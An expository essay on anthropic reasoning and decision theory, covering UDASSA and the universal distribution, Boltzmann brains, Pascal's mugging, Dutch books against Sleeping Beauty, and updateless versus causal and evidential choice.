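### Counting people or measuring matter

The obvious rule, giving every observer in a world an equal share, cannot work if the world has infinitely many observers. Dai (1999) pointed out in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations* that nobody can be equally likely to be each of infinitely many observers, just as no agent can weight infinitely many worlds equally.

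If the agent averages over a region and lets the region grow, the average may never converge, or it may depend on the order of counting. Suppose there is an endless row of houses, each with three happy people and one unhappy one. Counting house by house gives 75% happy. But if someone repeatedly counts the next happy person along the row and then the next three unhappy people, she gets 25%, even though she also eventually reaches everybody.

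Another rule is to weight observers by size or duration, such as brain volume or lifespan. The agent then doesn't have to decide where one observer ends and the next begins. But people with larger brains would count for more, and the total brain volume in an infinite world would still be infinite. To get a finite total, the agent would also have to discount distant matter, which means choosing a centre and a rate. Matolcsi, for example, chose a discount of 1% per billion years from the Big Bang.

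Weighting locations by simplicity gives a finite total without a separate discount. This is the idea behind UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption".

### Programs made of coin tosses

Take a computer that can run any program and feed it random bits, tossing a coin for each one. A particular 5-bit program comes up with probability 1/32, and a particular 7-bit program with probability 1/128. The *universal distribution* gives a pattern x the total probability of all the programs that output it:

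m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), where the sum runs over the programs p that output x.

If one 5-bit program and two 7-bit programs output x, and no others do, x has a weight of 1/32 + 1/128 + 1/128, or 3/64. The shortest program usually contributes most. By convention, no complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most one.

UDASSA applies this to an observer-moment as follows.

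1. Record the moment as a string of bits, such as a scan of everything in a brain that affects what its owner is experiencing.
2. Find the programs that output this string. The shortest ones probably have two parts. One part produces a world, and the other gives directions to a place in that world and explains how to read the string from what is there.
3. If the world takes n bits and the directions take m bits, that program contributes 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁾.
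4. Add up the contributions of all the programs.

Suppose a world has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and contains 1,024 locations that are equally hard to find. Picking out one of them takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so each location has a weight of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁰⁾ and together they have the world's full weight. With 2,048 locations, each would need 11 bits and have half as much weight, so the total would not change. Even an endless list of locations has a finite total weight. If the directions to them are 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, their shares of the world's weight are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to one. These shares are unequal, as they have to be when the list is endless.

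Describing a universe and then locating one brain in it may take fewer bits than describing the brain directly. The laws of physics may have a short description. The visible universe has room for about 2²⁸⁰ brains, so specifying the location of one takes about 280 bits, and picking out one second since the Big Bang takes about 60 more. A scan of the brain itself would take billions of bits.

Nobody has proved that the shortest program has this form. One reader of Paul Christiano's post *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* asked whether all of general relativity and quantum mechanics is implicit in the mental state of Socrates. A shorter and stranger program might produce the same thoughts.

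Counting the length of the directions also prevents the agent from giving too much weight to worlds that contain everything. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, considers the string made by writing out the binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). A short program produces this string, and a complete record of our universe appears somewhere in it. But the record is a binary number, so specifying its place in the sequence takes as many bits as writing it out. Hutter proposes judging a theory by its own length plus the length of a description of the observer's location.

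The same reasoning applies to a crystal. Its atoms vibrate in so many ways that someone could pick out a series of vibrations to match any thought, but the directions for finding them would have to list every one, and so would be as long as the thought itself. An encrypted simulation of a mind also looks like noise, but if the key exists somewhere, the directions can specify where to find it and how to decrypt the mind with it. The wiki page *UDASSA* suggests that such a mind loses weight only for the extra bits needed to find the key.

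### Does it agree with SSA or SIA?

UDASSA can agree with SSA, with SIA or with neither, depending on the length of the shortest directions to each location. In Sleeping Beauty, if the shortest directions to all three wakings have the same length, the wakings have equal weight, as under SIA. If it takes one bit to say how the coin landed, and a second bit to give the day if it landed tails, then heads has half the weight and each tails waking has a quarter, as under SSA. If, after the bit for the coin, "first waking" takes one more bit and "second waking" takes two, whichever way the coin landed, then heads has two-fifths of the weight, which agrees with neither.

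| Directions to a waking | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length for all three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Coin, then the day only if tails | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Coin, then position in a list | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

A Beauty who valued her wakings according to the last row would pay up to 60p for Armstrong's coupon on tails. She would also care twice as much about herself on Monday as on Tuesday, which does not follow from either SSA or SIA.

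Supporters of UDASSA usually say that making a second copy of someone doubles her weight. Whether this is consistent with the example of the 1,024 locations depends on what the directions list. If they list people, every new person makes the list longer and leaves less weight for everyone else. If they list positions in space, an address is the same length whether or not anyone lives there, so putting a copy in an empty room adds a second address that leads to her without lengthening the first.

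With addresses in space, crowding matters more than size. If a universe doubles in size at the same population density, every address becomes one bit longer and the total weight of its people stays the same. If twice as many people live in the same space, their total weight doubles. A Presumptuous Philosopher who used these weights would therefore favour a universe for being a trillion times more crowded, but not for being a trillion times larger.

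### How Dai came to give it up

*ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (Dai, 1998) invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist, and UDASSA grew out of the discussions on that list. In a message quoted in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999), Dai compared a person's measure to the odds of being dealt a particular hand of cards. A player who can see her cards doesn't need the odds to play them, but the odds help explain why she got them. Dai thought a difference in measure might similarly help explain why Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, was himself rather than an alien.

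Finney, who became the theory's main expositor, used the universal distribution in *UD + ASSA* (2005) to say what exists and how much. He connected it with experience through the absolute self-selection assumption, under which you treat your present observer-moment as randomly chosen from all observer-moments. He summed this up as "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." He admitted that this seems to allow that you might be a table or the number 3, which has a very short program. An updateless agent can ignore the number 3 whatever its weight, since nobody can help or harm it.

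By then Dai had already outlined an alternative, eight years before he published it as UDT. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, imagines an oracle that answers people's questions but is not sentient, so it belongs to nobody's reference class. It looks through all possible worlds for instances of itself considering the same question, and gives the answer that would be best for all of them to give. Dai argued that people could make decisions the same way.

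In 2007 Dai explained in two messages why he had moved away from UDASSA. In the first, which he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, a mad scientist has trapped a man's mind in a computer. The scientist will throw a ten-sided die and will support the man's family if the man correctly guesses whether it landed on 0. If it does land on 0, the scientist makes 90 copies of the man before he guesses. Across the ten possible outcomes, 91 of the 100 men who face the question are in the world where the die landed on 0. But the man should guess "not 0", because his family then gets the money in nine worlds out of ten, and the number of copies does not matter to them.

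One reader objected that UDASSA may not give 91% here, because specifying which copy one is takes extra bits. If the 91 men share the weight of a single man, the chance of 0 stays at 10% and the guess is right. But this objection works only because the example uses copies. The scientist could instead raise the man's weight in some other way, and his family would still not benefit. So an agent should weight the places where its choices do good or harm, which may not be the places where it makes them.

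In the second message, *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) criticized the universal distribution itself. Each of the infinitely many universal computers has its own version of the distribution, and he could not imagine what would justify choosing one. Computation is also only a small part of mathematics, so a distribution over programs leaves out any world that no program can produce. Dai tried weighting worlds by the length of their descriptions in set theory, which covers more of mathematics, but he still had to choose a version of set theory, and some conceivable structures were missing. He worried that an AI built to use UDASSA would never believe in uncomputable phenomena, whatever it observed. Once he had stopped treating himself as a random sample, he no longer needed an objective measure to sample from.

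Christiano seems to have reinvented UDASSA in April 2011, in the post that led the reader to raise the case of Socrates. Dai had already replaced UDASSA with UDT, but UDT still needs weights. Even Dai's oracle looks only for instances of itself "with significant measure", and an updateless agent in an infinite world has to weight the people its choices affect. It can use UDASSA's weights for this without believing that it is a random sample of anything, whether it thinks the weights describe reality or how much it cares about each person.

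### A computer two atoms thick

Christiano was drawn to UDASSA partly by a puzzle about simulated minds. Suppose a computer two atoms thick is simulating someone, and an engineer slices it into two layers that each keep running the same simulation. The puzzle is whether there are now twice as many people to care about.

If the thick computer counted for as much as one thin one, slicing it would double the weight of whoever was simulated on it. But it is hard to say when the doubling would happen. The layers might be able to run independently before they separate, or they might keep comparing their results afterwards and destroy themselves if they ever disagreed. If the thick computer counts for as much as two thin ones, the weight stays the same at every stage. UDASSA can give this second answer because an address that leads to either layer of the thick computer leads to the simulation. The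 simulation therefore has twice as many addresses as it would on a thin computer, and slicing doesn't change that number.

Dai asked whether anyone would accept what follows from this. Suppose you discover that you are living on the thick computer, and its keeper offers to either move you to a thin computer or toss a coin and shut you down if it lands tails. According to UDASSA, both options halve your weight, so you should be indifferent between them, even though you would never notice the move and the coin toss might kill you. Similarly, someone who uploaded her mind to a tiny, very fast computer would lose most of her weight, because she would be harder to find in both space and time.

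A defender of UDASSA can reply that the directions don't have to be coordinates. They could be instructions to find the computer at an early stage and follow it through time. Shaving off a layer would not make these directions longer, so the mind would keep its weight. Slicing the computer in two would add one bit to specify which half to follow, and the halves would share the original weight. Most people want these answers in both cases. But nobody knows which kind of directions is shorter, and it would be easy to choose the kind that gives the answer one already likes.

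### Brains that form by chance

The best argument for UDASSA may be its treatment of *Boltzmann brains*. Many physicists expect the universe to end in a heat death, with its matter drifting in disorder. Very rarely, some of that matter will come together by chance as a working brain with false memories, and then fall apart. If the disorder lasts forever, infinitely many of these brains will have exactly your present thoughts. If every observer-moment has equal weight, you should think you are almost certainly one of them.

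*Law without law* (2017) imagines a man called Bob who lives on a planet, in a universe that also contains about 10⁹⁰ chance copies of his present state. If every copy counts equally, whatever typically happens to the chance copies next is about 10⁹⁰ times likelier than an ordinary next moment. But it takes about 299 bits to pick out one of 10⁹⁰ copies, so their number alone need not give them more total weight than Bob. The paper itself uses the universal distribution differently, to predict an observer's next state directly from the present one. According to *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017), this favours continuations that follow the regularities so far.

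UDASSA at first seems to give the chance brains even less weight. If a brain is as complex as a pattern of N bits, the disordered matter has to rearrange itself about 2ᴺ times before that brain appears. Specifying when it appears therefore takes about N bits, and because N is astronomically large, the brain's weight is practically zero.

However, there are much shorter directions to a chance brain. A program can find your ordinary brain first, then search the disorder after the heat death for the first exact match. That might add only about 20 bits to the program, however long the search takes. The chance brain would then have about a millionth of the ordinary brain's weight. Later matches would add more, but their weights shrink fast enough that the total is finite.

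This is still much better than near certainty. An agent can also do almost nothing for a brain that is about to fall apart, so the low stakes reduce its already small weight further, and the agent can plan as if it were on a planet.

### The stranger's offer again

UDASSA also changes *Pascal's mugging*, the problem of the stranger who asks for £5. Suppose he offers to create N happy people by magic, that finding his street takes 100 bits, and that worlds where he is telling the truth take 40 more bits to describe than ordinary ones. Finding one of the N people takes a further log₂N bits, so together they have a weight of about 2⁻¹⁴⁰, whatever N is. The ice cream that the £5 would otherwise buy has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in the ordinary world, which is about a trillion times as much. The agent should therefore keep its money unless creating a happy person is more than a trillion times as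 good as an ice cream.

Unlike Hanson's penalty for large offers, this one falls on the people the agent would help, so an updateless agent can use it.

These figures assume that the shortest directions to the N people go through the stranger. If he created enough people to fill most of the universe, a random address there would probably lead to one of them, and their total weight could approach that of the whole world. He could then raise his offer by promising a more crowded universe, but only up to that limit. Whether the agent should refuse still depends on how improbable his story is.

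### Which computer, and which landmarks?

All these weights depend on the choice of computer, which troubled Dai. Any universal computer can imitate any other given a suitable translating program, so two versions of the universal distribution differ by at most a constant factor for every pattern. Finney thought this made the universal distribution perhaps the only natural choice. But if the translating program is 100 bits long, the factor can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

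The choice of computer often matters little to a forecaster, because enough data makes up for a bad choice. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) describes Solomonoff's central result, that the forecasts converge rapidly to the true probabilities if those are computable. But an agent cannot learn from data how to divide its weight between two people who have exactly the same experiences. On some computers, the instruction to search the disorder after the heat death might be so short that a brain formed there by chance outweighs an ordinary brain with the same experiences.

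The rule can also treat people very unequally for trivial reasons. Suppose Beauty wakes once in Room 1 and once in Room 2, and the directions to each waking contain the room number in binary. If each extra digit divides a waking's weight by three, then Room 1 (written as 1) has three times the weight of Room 2 (written as 10). At each waking, someone offers her a deal that gains $30 in Room 1 and loses $70 in Room 2. By these weights, the deal is worth ¾ × 30 − ¼ × 70, or $5, so she should accept, even though accepting at both wakings always loses her $40 in total.

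Real directions are unlikely to use room numbers, but they could use landmarks. If a supermassive black hole is easy to describe, people near it can be found with shorter directions than people far away. Directions that are ten bits shorter give someone 1,024 times as much weight. Christiano accepted that the theory has many such odd results, but thought that most landmarks matter little because describing them also takes bits. The wiki page on UDASSA objects that small differences in distance should matter too, so your weight could rise and fall as you walk around a park, although you would not feel any more or less real.

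Even after choosing a computer, the agent can't calculate the weights exactly. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that the universal distribution is not computable, although a program can approach it from below. In practice, people guess what the shortest directions would be. Different guesses gave Beauty three different sets of weights, and for a question about the real universe, it is hard to make even a first guess.

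### Building obelisks and writing down worlds

An agent that can make itself a landmark has a reason to do so. Suppose it takes about 20 bits to pick out one of a galaxy's million civilisations, but only 12 bits to specify "the one with the largest golden obelisk". The civilisation that builds this obelisk shortens its description by about 8 bits, which multiplies its weight by about 256. An event held at the obelisk then matters about 256 times as much as it otherwise would.

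The other civilisations have the same incentive. The first obelisks might do some good, because they would shift weight from lifeless rock to inhabited planets. After that, each civilisation could gain mainly at the expense of the others, and all of them might put most of their resources into obelisks. They could agree to limit the race or build one obelisk together, but some would probably defect. (They might find it more effective to run some enormous but easily described calculation, such as working out very late digits of π. That would hardly be less wasteful.)

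A stranger scheme gives weight to a world that nobody ever runs. Suppose people in a simple but unpleasant universe design the laws of a better one, where life can go on forever. They add detailed copies of their brains to the design, which brings the program for the new world to 10¹⁶ bits. A random program will almost certainly not match it, so the new world has practically no weight. They can't simulate it either, because that would take forever.

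But they can print the program and paste copies all over their galaxies. A short program can then produce their universe, find the most common piece of text in it, and run that text. If the extra instructions for finding and running the text take 200 bits, the new world has 2⁻²⁰⁰ times the weight of the old one. That is small, but far more than it had before. Carving the program on an obelisk might shorten the instructions further. Printing copies of the program is therefore enough to give the new world's inhabitants much more weight.

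One proposed remedy is to penalise programs for their running time as well as their length. But the usual penalty depends only on the logarithm of the running time, so doubling the time adds only one bit to the penalty. Ordinary life on Earth also takes billions of years to compute, and the early years of the new world might take little longer.

These schemes are especially troubling if weight measures how real something is, because a civilisation could then make itself more real with gold or paper. Someone who thinks weights express only how much she cares can decide not to care about obelisks, but she then needs a reason to keep caring about other short descriptions.

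### From simple programs to simple distributions

UDASSA also seems to have trouble with ordinary chance. Suppose a woman tosses a coin a million times in a universe so large that every possible sequence occurs somewhere. Her record of the results will almost certainly have no pattern, so specifying it takes about a million bits. If longer descriptions get lower weight, it seems she should have expected a simpler record. One reader asked Christiano whether he would expect to see ten heads in a row more often than once in 1,024 attempts. He said no, then added that the probability might be slightly higher. A similar worry arises if the laws of physics contain a constant with endless patternless digits, since no short program could produce it.

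The usual fix is to let the short program describe a probability distribution from which the observation is drawn at random. "A million tosses of a fair coin" is a very simple distribution. Each record has a tiny share of its weight, but nearly all records are patternless, so the patternless ones together have nearly all the weight. The woman should therefore have expected a record like hers. Similarly, an unexplained constant could be a random draw from a simple range of values.

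This is less of a change than it seems. *On the Computability of AIXI* states that the universal distribution over sequences has two equivalent definitions, one using programs and the other using a mixture of distributions. The equivalence rests on a correspondence between the machines that run the programs and the distributions in the mixture, which *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) sets out and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses. (Strictly, these are semimeasures, whose weights may add up to less than one.)

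The example of the 1,024 locations shows why. A short program can copy the next million bits of its random input to its output. Each million-bit record needs a million more bits than the program, but there are 2^1,000,000 of them, so together they have as much weight as the program. It was a mistake to assume that records with long descriptions have little weight together because each has little on its own.

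The repair also makes it easier to locate an observer in Everett's branching universe. Listing every split since the Big Bang could take more bits than describing her brain directly, but the directions can instead use the short instruction "choose a branch with probability equal to its squared amplitude". Using the amplitude without squaring it would take extra instructions, because the amplitudes don't add up to one and the program would have to rescale them. This is a reason to prefer the Born rule under UDASSA, though a weaker one than Greaves and Wallace offered. The rule becomes part of the simplest description that fits our observations, like any other law of physics.

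Boltzmann brains need a new argument, however, because they too can have a lot of weight in total even if each has a long description. One simple distribution spreads weight evenly over the first 100 billion years of the universe, which contain hardly any Boltzmann brains. Another spreads it evenly over a vastly longer period, in which nearly all brains are Boltzmann brains. The two distributions are about equally easy to describe. But most Boltzmann brains experience only noise, so orderly experiences make up a far smaller share of the second distribution than of the first. A policy for someone who sees an orderly world therefore takes effect mainly on planets, by weight.

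The repair does not stop the obelisk race. "A random moment within a mile of the largest obelisk" is also a simple distribution, so people who live there still get extra weight. The posters still work, because a distribution can begin with the most common text in the universe as easily as a program can. The agent still has to choose a computer, since a distribution that is simple on one may be complicated on another.

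## Is it right to refuse to update?

An agent that refuses to update keeps using the same weights for worlds and locations after it learns something. The main argument for this is that agents who update will sometimes accept a series of bets that loses them money however things turn out. Such a series is called a *Dutch book*, and it is *diachronic* if the bets come at different times, as in a version Rachael Briggs devised for Sleeping Beauty.

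### A sure loss for Beauty

Suppose Beauty updates by SIA and reasons evidentially, so she thinks that if she accepts a bet at one waking, she accepts it at the other too. She values a dollar equally at every waking. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a LessWrong post from 2024, gives Briggs's stakes, which include a small bonus to make each bet attractive. (EDT is evidential decision theory.) With a bonus of $1, the bets work like this:

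1. On Sunday, researchers offer Beauty a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Her credence in heads is 1/2, so the bet is worth ½ × 17 − ½ × 14 = $1.50, and she accepts.
2. At each waking, they offer a bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. Her credence in tails is now 2/3. She also expects to win twice on tails, because she will make the same choice on both days. The bet is therefore worth ⅓ × (−19) + ⅔ × 12, or about $1.67, and she accepts again.

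| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +17 | −14 |
| Monday's bet | −19 | +6 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | +6 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

She loses $2 either way, and she could have worked this out on Sunday.

An updateless Beauty scores each whole policy by its expected value under her prior. Accepting only Sunday's bet is worth $1.50, accepting only the waking bets is worth −$3.50, and accepting everything is worth −$2. She therefore accepts Sunday's bet and refuses the others. She will never accept a complete Dutch book if her policy covers every bet in it, because bets that together lose in every world have a negative score, while refusing them all scores zero.

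### Counting the second waking once

The Beauty who updates counts her second waking twice, like the gnome who recommended paying 80p for a coupon. She could avoid this by giving up either SIA or evidential reasoning, but if she gave up both, she would undercount that waking.

Christopher Hitchcock had earlier devised a Dutch book against a Beauty who uses SSA and reasons causally. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) gives stakes for it that include a $1 bonus for winning each bet. Sunday's bet wins $16 on tails and loses $15 on heads, and each waking bet wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails. This Beauty considers each waking bet separately and sees an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. She accepts, and her bets lose $4 in total on either heads or tails. The table shows what each kind of Beauty thinks a waking bet is worth if it pays h on heads and t on tails.

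| How Beauty reasons | Formula | Briggs's waking bet | Hitchcock's waking bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA, evidential | (h + 4t)/3 | +1.67 | −9.67 |
| SIA, causal | (h + 2t)/3 | −2.33 | −3.00 |
| SSA, evidential | (h + 2t)/2 | −3.50 | −4.50 |
| SSA, causal | (h + t)/2 | −6.50 | +0.50 |
| Updateless | (h + 2t)/2 | −3.50 | −4.50 |

A causal reasoner with SIA counts the second waking in her credence, and an evidential reasoner with SSA counts it in the consequences. Their formulas differ only by a factor of 3/2, so both accept the same bets as an updateless Beauty. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of the answer 1/2, relies on this agreement. It notes Briggs's point that Hitchcock's Dutch book works against a believer in 1/2 only if she also reasons causally, and argues that causal reasoning doesn't suit the problem.

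The agreement has limits. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that a causal reasoner with SIA odds gets the highest expected payoff in additive games, where the total payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each waking. She is safe from Dutch books if she knows from the start which bets she will face, her bets don't affect her later wakings or each other's results, and she faces the same bet wherever she has the same information.

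The evidential reasoner needs a version of SSA whose reference class contains only observer-moments with exactly her present evidence. She then drops the worlds where nobody has that evidence and keeps the relative weights of the rest. Meacham, in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, compares credence under such a rule to water in a tank with a compartment for each world. When one location in a world is ruled out, its water moves to the remaining locations in that compartment. Water flows into other compartments only when a whole world is ruled out. Under the rule Elga used, the tank has no inner walls, so water from a ruled-out location spreads to the remaining locations in every world.

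Even this reasoner can face a sure loss. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer 2015) shows that a Dutch book can work against evidential reasoners whether they favour 1/2 or 1/3, if they treat a choice as evidence about what they would do with different but "symmetric" information. Suppose Beauty wakes in a red or a blue room. On heads the colour is random, and on tails she wakes once in each. Seeing red rules out half the weight of heads but none of the weight of tails, so her credence in tails rises to 2/3 without SIA. If she also thinks she would choose the same way in a blue room, she values Briggs's waking bet at $1.67 and accepts it. The updateless Beauty still refuses, because on her prior odds the expected value of accepting in both rooms is −$3.50, and that of accepting only in red rooms is ¼ × (−19) + ½ × 6, or −$1.75.

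Abramowitz objects that all these arguments assume Beauty wants the highest expected winnings. Suppose instead that she bets a fraction of her wealth at even odds, and wants it to grow as fast as possible over many repetitions. If she stakes a fraction b on tails at each waking, then on Sunday she maximizes

½ log(1 − b) + log(1 + b).

On waking with SIA odds, she maximizes two thirds of the same quantity, so she stakes a third of her wealth from either point of view. Abramowitz proves that believers in 1/3 who bet for growth are safe from Dutch books and that believers in 1/2 are not. But the proof assumes that the believer in 1/2 judges each bet by itself, as a causal reasoner would. If she counted both bets she makes when the coin lands tails, she would accept the same bets as the believer in 1/3 and be equally safe.

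### Finding the best policy from the inside

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer asked more generally when an agent who chooses from within a situation will agree with the best policy chosen in advance. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) re-prove their results in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. In these games, a single player may forget what she has seen or done. Her plan may involve chance, and at each decision she asks whether to depart from it.

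- The causal reasoner considers departing just this once. She uses a generalized SIA, which weights each location by how often her plan takes her there.
- The evidential reasoner considers departing wherever she has the same information. She uses the narrow kind of SSA.

A plan is stable for a reasoner if no departure she considers looks better to her. The theorem is that the best policy is always stable for the evidential reasoner, and any plan stable for her is also stable for the causal reasoner. A game in the same paper shows that neither implication holds in reverse in general, but the two reasoners' tests for stability coincide if the player never passes through the same situation twice in one history.

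The player sees a screen with buttons marked left, centre and right, and may see it a second time without remembering the first. A final screen offers X and Y. She wins 5 by pressing left, then right, then X. She wins 1 by pressing right the first time and then Y. Anything else pays nothing.

| Plan | Average payoff | Stable for the causal reasoner? | Stable for the evidential reasoner? |
|---|---|---|---|
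| Always centre; X at the end | 0 | Yes | No |
| Always right; Y at the end | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Left or right at random; X at the end | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

A causal reasoner who always presses centre sees no point in pressing left once, because she expects to press centre next time. The evidential reasoner sees that pressing left or right at random on every visit would be worth 1.25 on average. But she can also get stuck at the plan worth 1. She should always press right while she plans to choose Y at the end, and should choose Y while she plans to press right, so she would have to change both together to do better.

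We can picture each plan as a point on a landscape whose height is the average payoff. In the causal test, the agent considers only the slope at that point. The slope in the direction of an act equals the value the causal reasoner sees in that act, multiplied by the expected number of visits. In the evidential test, the agent looks for the highest point in one direction at a time. The best policy is the highest point of all, so it passes both tests. For the absent-minded driver, that policy is to drive on two times in three. An agent who already follows the best policy can therefore update and reason in either way without wanting to abandon it. But neither way of reasoning guarantees that an agent will find that policy.

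Gaining a memory can leave an agent worse off if she accepts any stable plan. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives a game in which the best plan is the only stable one when the player lacks a memory, but worse plans are also stable when she has it. Those worse plans include bad choices at points she never expects to reach, so she has no occasion to correct them. An agent who chooses the best plan overall cannot lose in this way, because she can always ignore what she remembers.

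Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the question beyond exact copies. They start with Newcomb's problem, in which an open box holds $1,000 and a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box. Causal reasoners usually take both boxes, since the prediction has already happened. But if you think there is an even chance that you are a simulation the predictor is running to make its prediction, taking only the closed box is worth $499,500 more than taking both (½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000).

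Cooper and colleagues prove that there are always beliefs about one's location that make the best policy acceptable to a causal reasoner, provided that the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's. If the predictor's behaviour changes abruptly, in some cases no reasonable beliefs will do this. Even the smooth cases can require strange beliefs. In one, a woman's twin acts as if she had run three simulations of the woman at each of two wakings, so the woman has to be 6/7 confident that she is one of those simulations.

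An updateless agent doesn't need such beliefs, but it must find the best policy, which can be extremely hard. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several algorithms on 61 problems with forgetful players. A leading commercial solver that looks for the best plan failed on all but tiny problems. Algorithms that look for plans stable under the causal test handled much larger ones, and the fastest of these were often orders of magnitude faster than the usual methods. A limited agent may therefore have to settle for a stable plan even if it would prefer to be updateless.

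### Does a sure loss show that Beauty was irrational?

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts that Beauty's bets in Briggs's Dutch book lose money together, but argues that each decision was right when she made it. If she can commit on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the waking bet, since she has nothing to update on yet and can see that the whole set loses. If she cannot commit, she wakes up thinking that tails is more likely, and given that credence the waking bet is good whatever she did on Sunday.

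This treats Beauty on Sunday and Beauty on Monday rather like two people. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends such a view, which he calls time-slice rationality. Two people can predictably bring about a result that is bad for both without either being irrational, and Hedden sees no reason to hold one person at two times to a stricter standard.

*Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) defends the assumption that Hedden rejects. Schwarz argues that an agent should keep beliefs that her earlier evidence supported, even if her later evidence does not. Otherwise she becomes vulnerable to simple Dutch books, foreseeably makes her beliefs less accurate, and can manipulate her evidence to become more confident of whatever she would like to be true. If Schwarz is right, consequences over time do bear on what one should believe. But he argues for holding on to what one has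 learned, which is very different from acting as if one had not learned it.

Both sides of the Sleeping Beauty debate have also tried to answer the Dutch book arguments against them. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that vulnerability to a Dutch book does not make Beauty irrational, at least if she assigns heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes. In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano argues that a Beauty who assigns 1/3 satisfies the standard principles of rationality and so is not vulnerable. That cannot be true if she uses evidential decision theory, because she is then vulnerable to Briggs's Dutch book.

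According to the defence of updating, refusing to learn from one's location can also lead to bad bets. Suppose ten people close their eyes while someone tosses a coin, then puts a red jacket on one of them at random if it lands heads and on all ten if it lands tails. Each person in a jacket may take a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. A woman who finds herself in a jacket, and who uses the narrow kind of SSA, still thinks heads has a chance of 1/2. If she is selfish, she values the deal at ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = $2. But before anyone got a jacket, a policy of accepting was worth 1/20 × 5 − ½ × 1 = −$0.25 to each person. A woman who updated by SIA would put the chance of heads at 1/11 and refuse the deal.

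This is a good objection to the narrow kind of SSA, but it doesn't affect UDT. The woman loses because she chooses from within the situation and leaves out relevant evidence. An updateless agent would calculate that the policy has an expected value of −$0.25 and refuse, without needing SIA.

Dai has raised a different doubt about judging theories by their results. Suppose 90% of a population is updateless and 10% reasons causally, and nobody can tell which is which. People are paired at random, and each chooses whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The updateless agents do best to cooperate, which earns them 2.7 on average, because they would get only 1 if they all defected. The causal reasoners defect and average 4.6, so the updateless agents earn less even though they chose the best policy available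 to them.

### Keeping beliefs while choosing by policy

If Beauty should update in whatever way avoids Dutch books, then what she believes about the coin depends on what she thinks about evidential reasoning. It also depends on whether she cares about her other wakings, since only an agent who does counts her winnings twice if the coin landed tails. But how much she cares about her other wakings should not affect how likely she thinks tails is, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* calls this way of forming beliefs "bizarrely ad hoc".

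In reply, one reader compared the problem to mixing purple paint. You can add the red before or after the blue, but if you do both, you add too much red. In the same way, Beauty can allow for her extra waking in her probabilities or in her utilities, but not in both. The post's author answered that SIA and evidential decision theory are not two recipes for the same thing, because SIA is about what an agent should believe and evidential decision theory is about what it should do.

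Carlsmith accepts that SIA sometimes conflicts with the policy one would have chosen in advance, and he recommends updateless choice to anyone troubled by this. But he warns against also giving up the idea of belief. People who are selfish or who reason causally still want to know whether humanity is likely to die out soon, and telling them that an updateless altruist wouldn't need to know doesn't answer their question. He is also surprised that some writers adjust their beliefs to make themselves bet a certain way when they could simply bet that way. Carl Shulman raised the opposite worry with him, that someone who believes in SIA but always acts as if it were false may be like a Democrat who opposes every policy of the Democrats.

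An example of Christiano's shows why Carlsmith's warning matters. You think a mathematical statement has a 50% chance of being true, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time shows "true". Suppose a hundred copies of you have each consulted their own calculator. If the statement is true, 99 of them see "true", and if it is false, one does. Ordinary updating gives odds of 99 to 1. An evidential agent who cares about all the copies then multiplies those odds by 99 again, because its choice wins 99 bets if the statement is true and loses one if it is false. It would risk up to $9,801 to win $1, when the best policy is to risk no more than $99.

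An evidential agent with the narrow kind of SSA stops at $99 because its credence stays at 50% even after it sees the calculator's answer. Someone sees "true" whether or not the statement is true, so the answer rules out neither possibility. In a universe large enough for every reading to occur somewhere, such an agent would never learn anything from a calculator. It would bet well, but its credence would be useless to anyone who wanted to know the answer. An agent that uses ordinary credences to answer questions and the updateless score to choose acts can avoid both bad bets and uninformative credences.

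### Acting for worlds that are not actual

Beauty's bets all pay off in whichever world is actual, but in the *counterfactual mugging* problem, an updateless agent gives up money for the sake of a world it knows is not actual. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it will give you $10,000 if it predicts that you would pay it $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks you for $100. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 by your prior, so an updateless agent pays.

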